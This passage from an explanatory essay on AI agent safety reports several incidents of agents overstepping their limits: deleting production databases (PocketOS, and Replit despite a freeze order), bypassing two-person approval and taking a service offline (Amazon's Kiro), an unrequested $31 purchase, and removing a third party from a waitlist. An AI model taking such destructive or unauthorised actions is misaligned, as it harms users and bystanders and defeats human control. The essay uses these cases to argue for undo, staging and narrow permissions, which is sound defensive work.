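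An agent's action can also affect someone who isn't part of the conversation. In one incident from Wang and colleagues, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The member had no way to correct the agent. Answers also become harder to correct once they leave the conversation, as Deloitte's did when the firm published its report.

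Reversal is possible only if the earlier state still exists somewhere. Software can help in three ways, which protect against different failures.

**Undo** keeps the old state for a while after the action. Railway's website already held deleted data for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the PocketOS agent used deleted it immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that after the incident, Railway applied the delay to both. The delay helps even when an agent acts too fast for anyone to react. The user still has to notice the problem within 48 hours, so the delay protects better against the loss of a whole database than against a silent error in one of its tables.

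**Staging** means the agent prepares a change that takes effect only when someone applies it. Until then, the user can refine the change as freely as they would refine an answer. Railway's own agent stages destructive operations, according to a summary on daily.dev. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. If the purchase had been staged, the journalist could have rejected the shopping cart. But staging depends on the reviewer noticing problems, and most testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study approved a dangerous command.

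**Narrower permissions** make some actions impossible, so they work even if nobody is paying attention. The token in the PocketOS case was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the main database. A token limited to domains would have stopped the agent at its first attempt. But someone has to predict what the agent will need, and a limit that is too tight will block useful work. Permissions also can't stop an agent that is allowed to fill in a price from entering the wrong one.

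Limits on an agent's access should fit its task, not the position of the person who assigns it. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given a bug to fix, it received an engineer's high-level access. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

An instruction typed into the conversation does not change an agent's permissions. Yue's request for confirmation seems to have disappeared when the software compressed the conversation. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order to freeze all changes. Both agents could still do what their users had forbidden. In the X-ray experiments, limits on the motors guarded against unsafe movements, and the scientist could cut the agents off from the instrument by closing one program. But a measurement can permanently alter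 the sample, in which case a correction is useful only if it comes before the agent acts.
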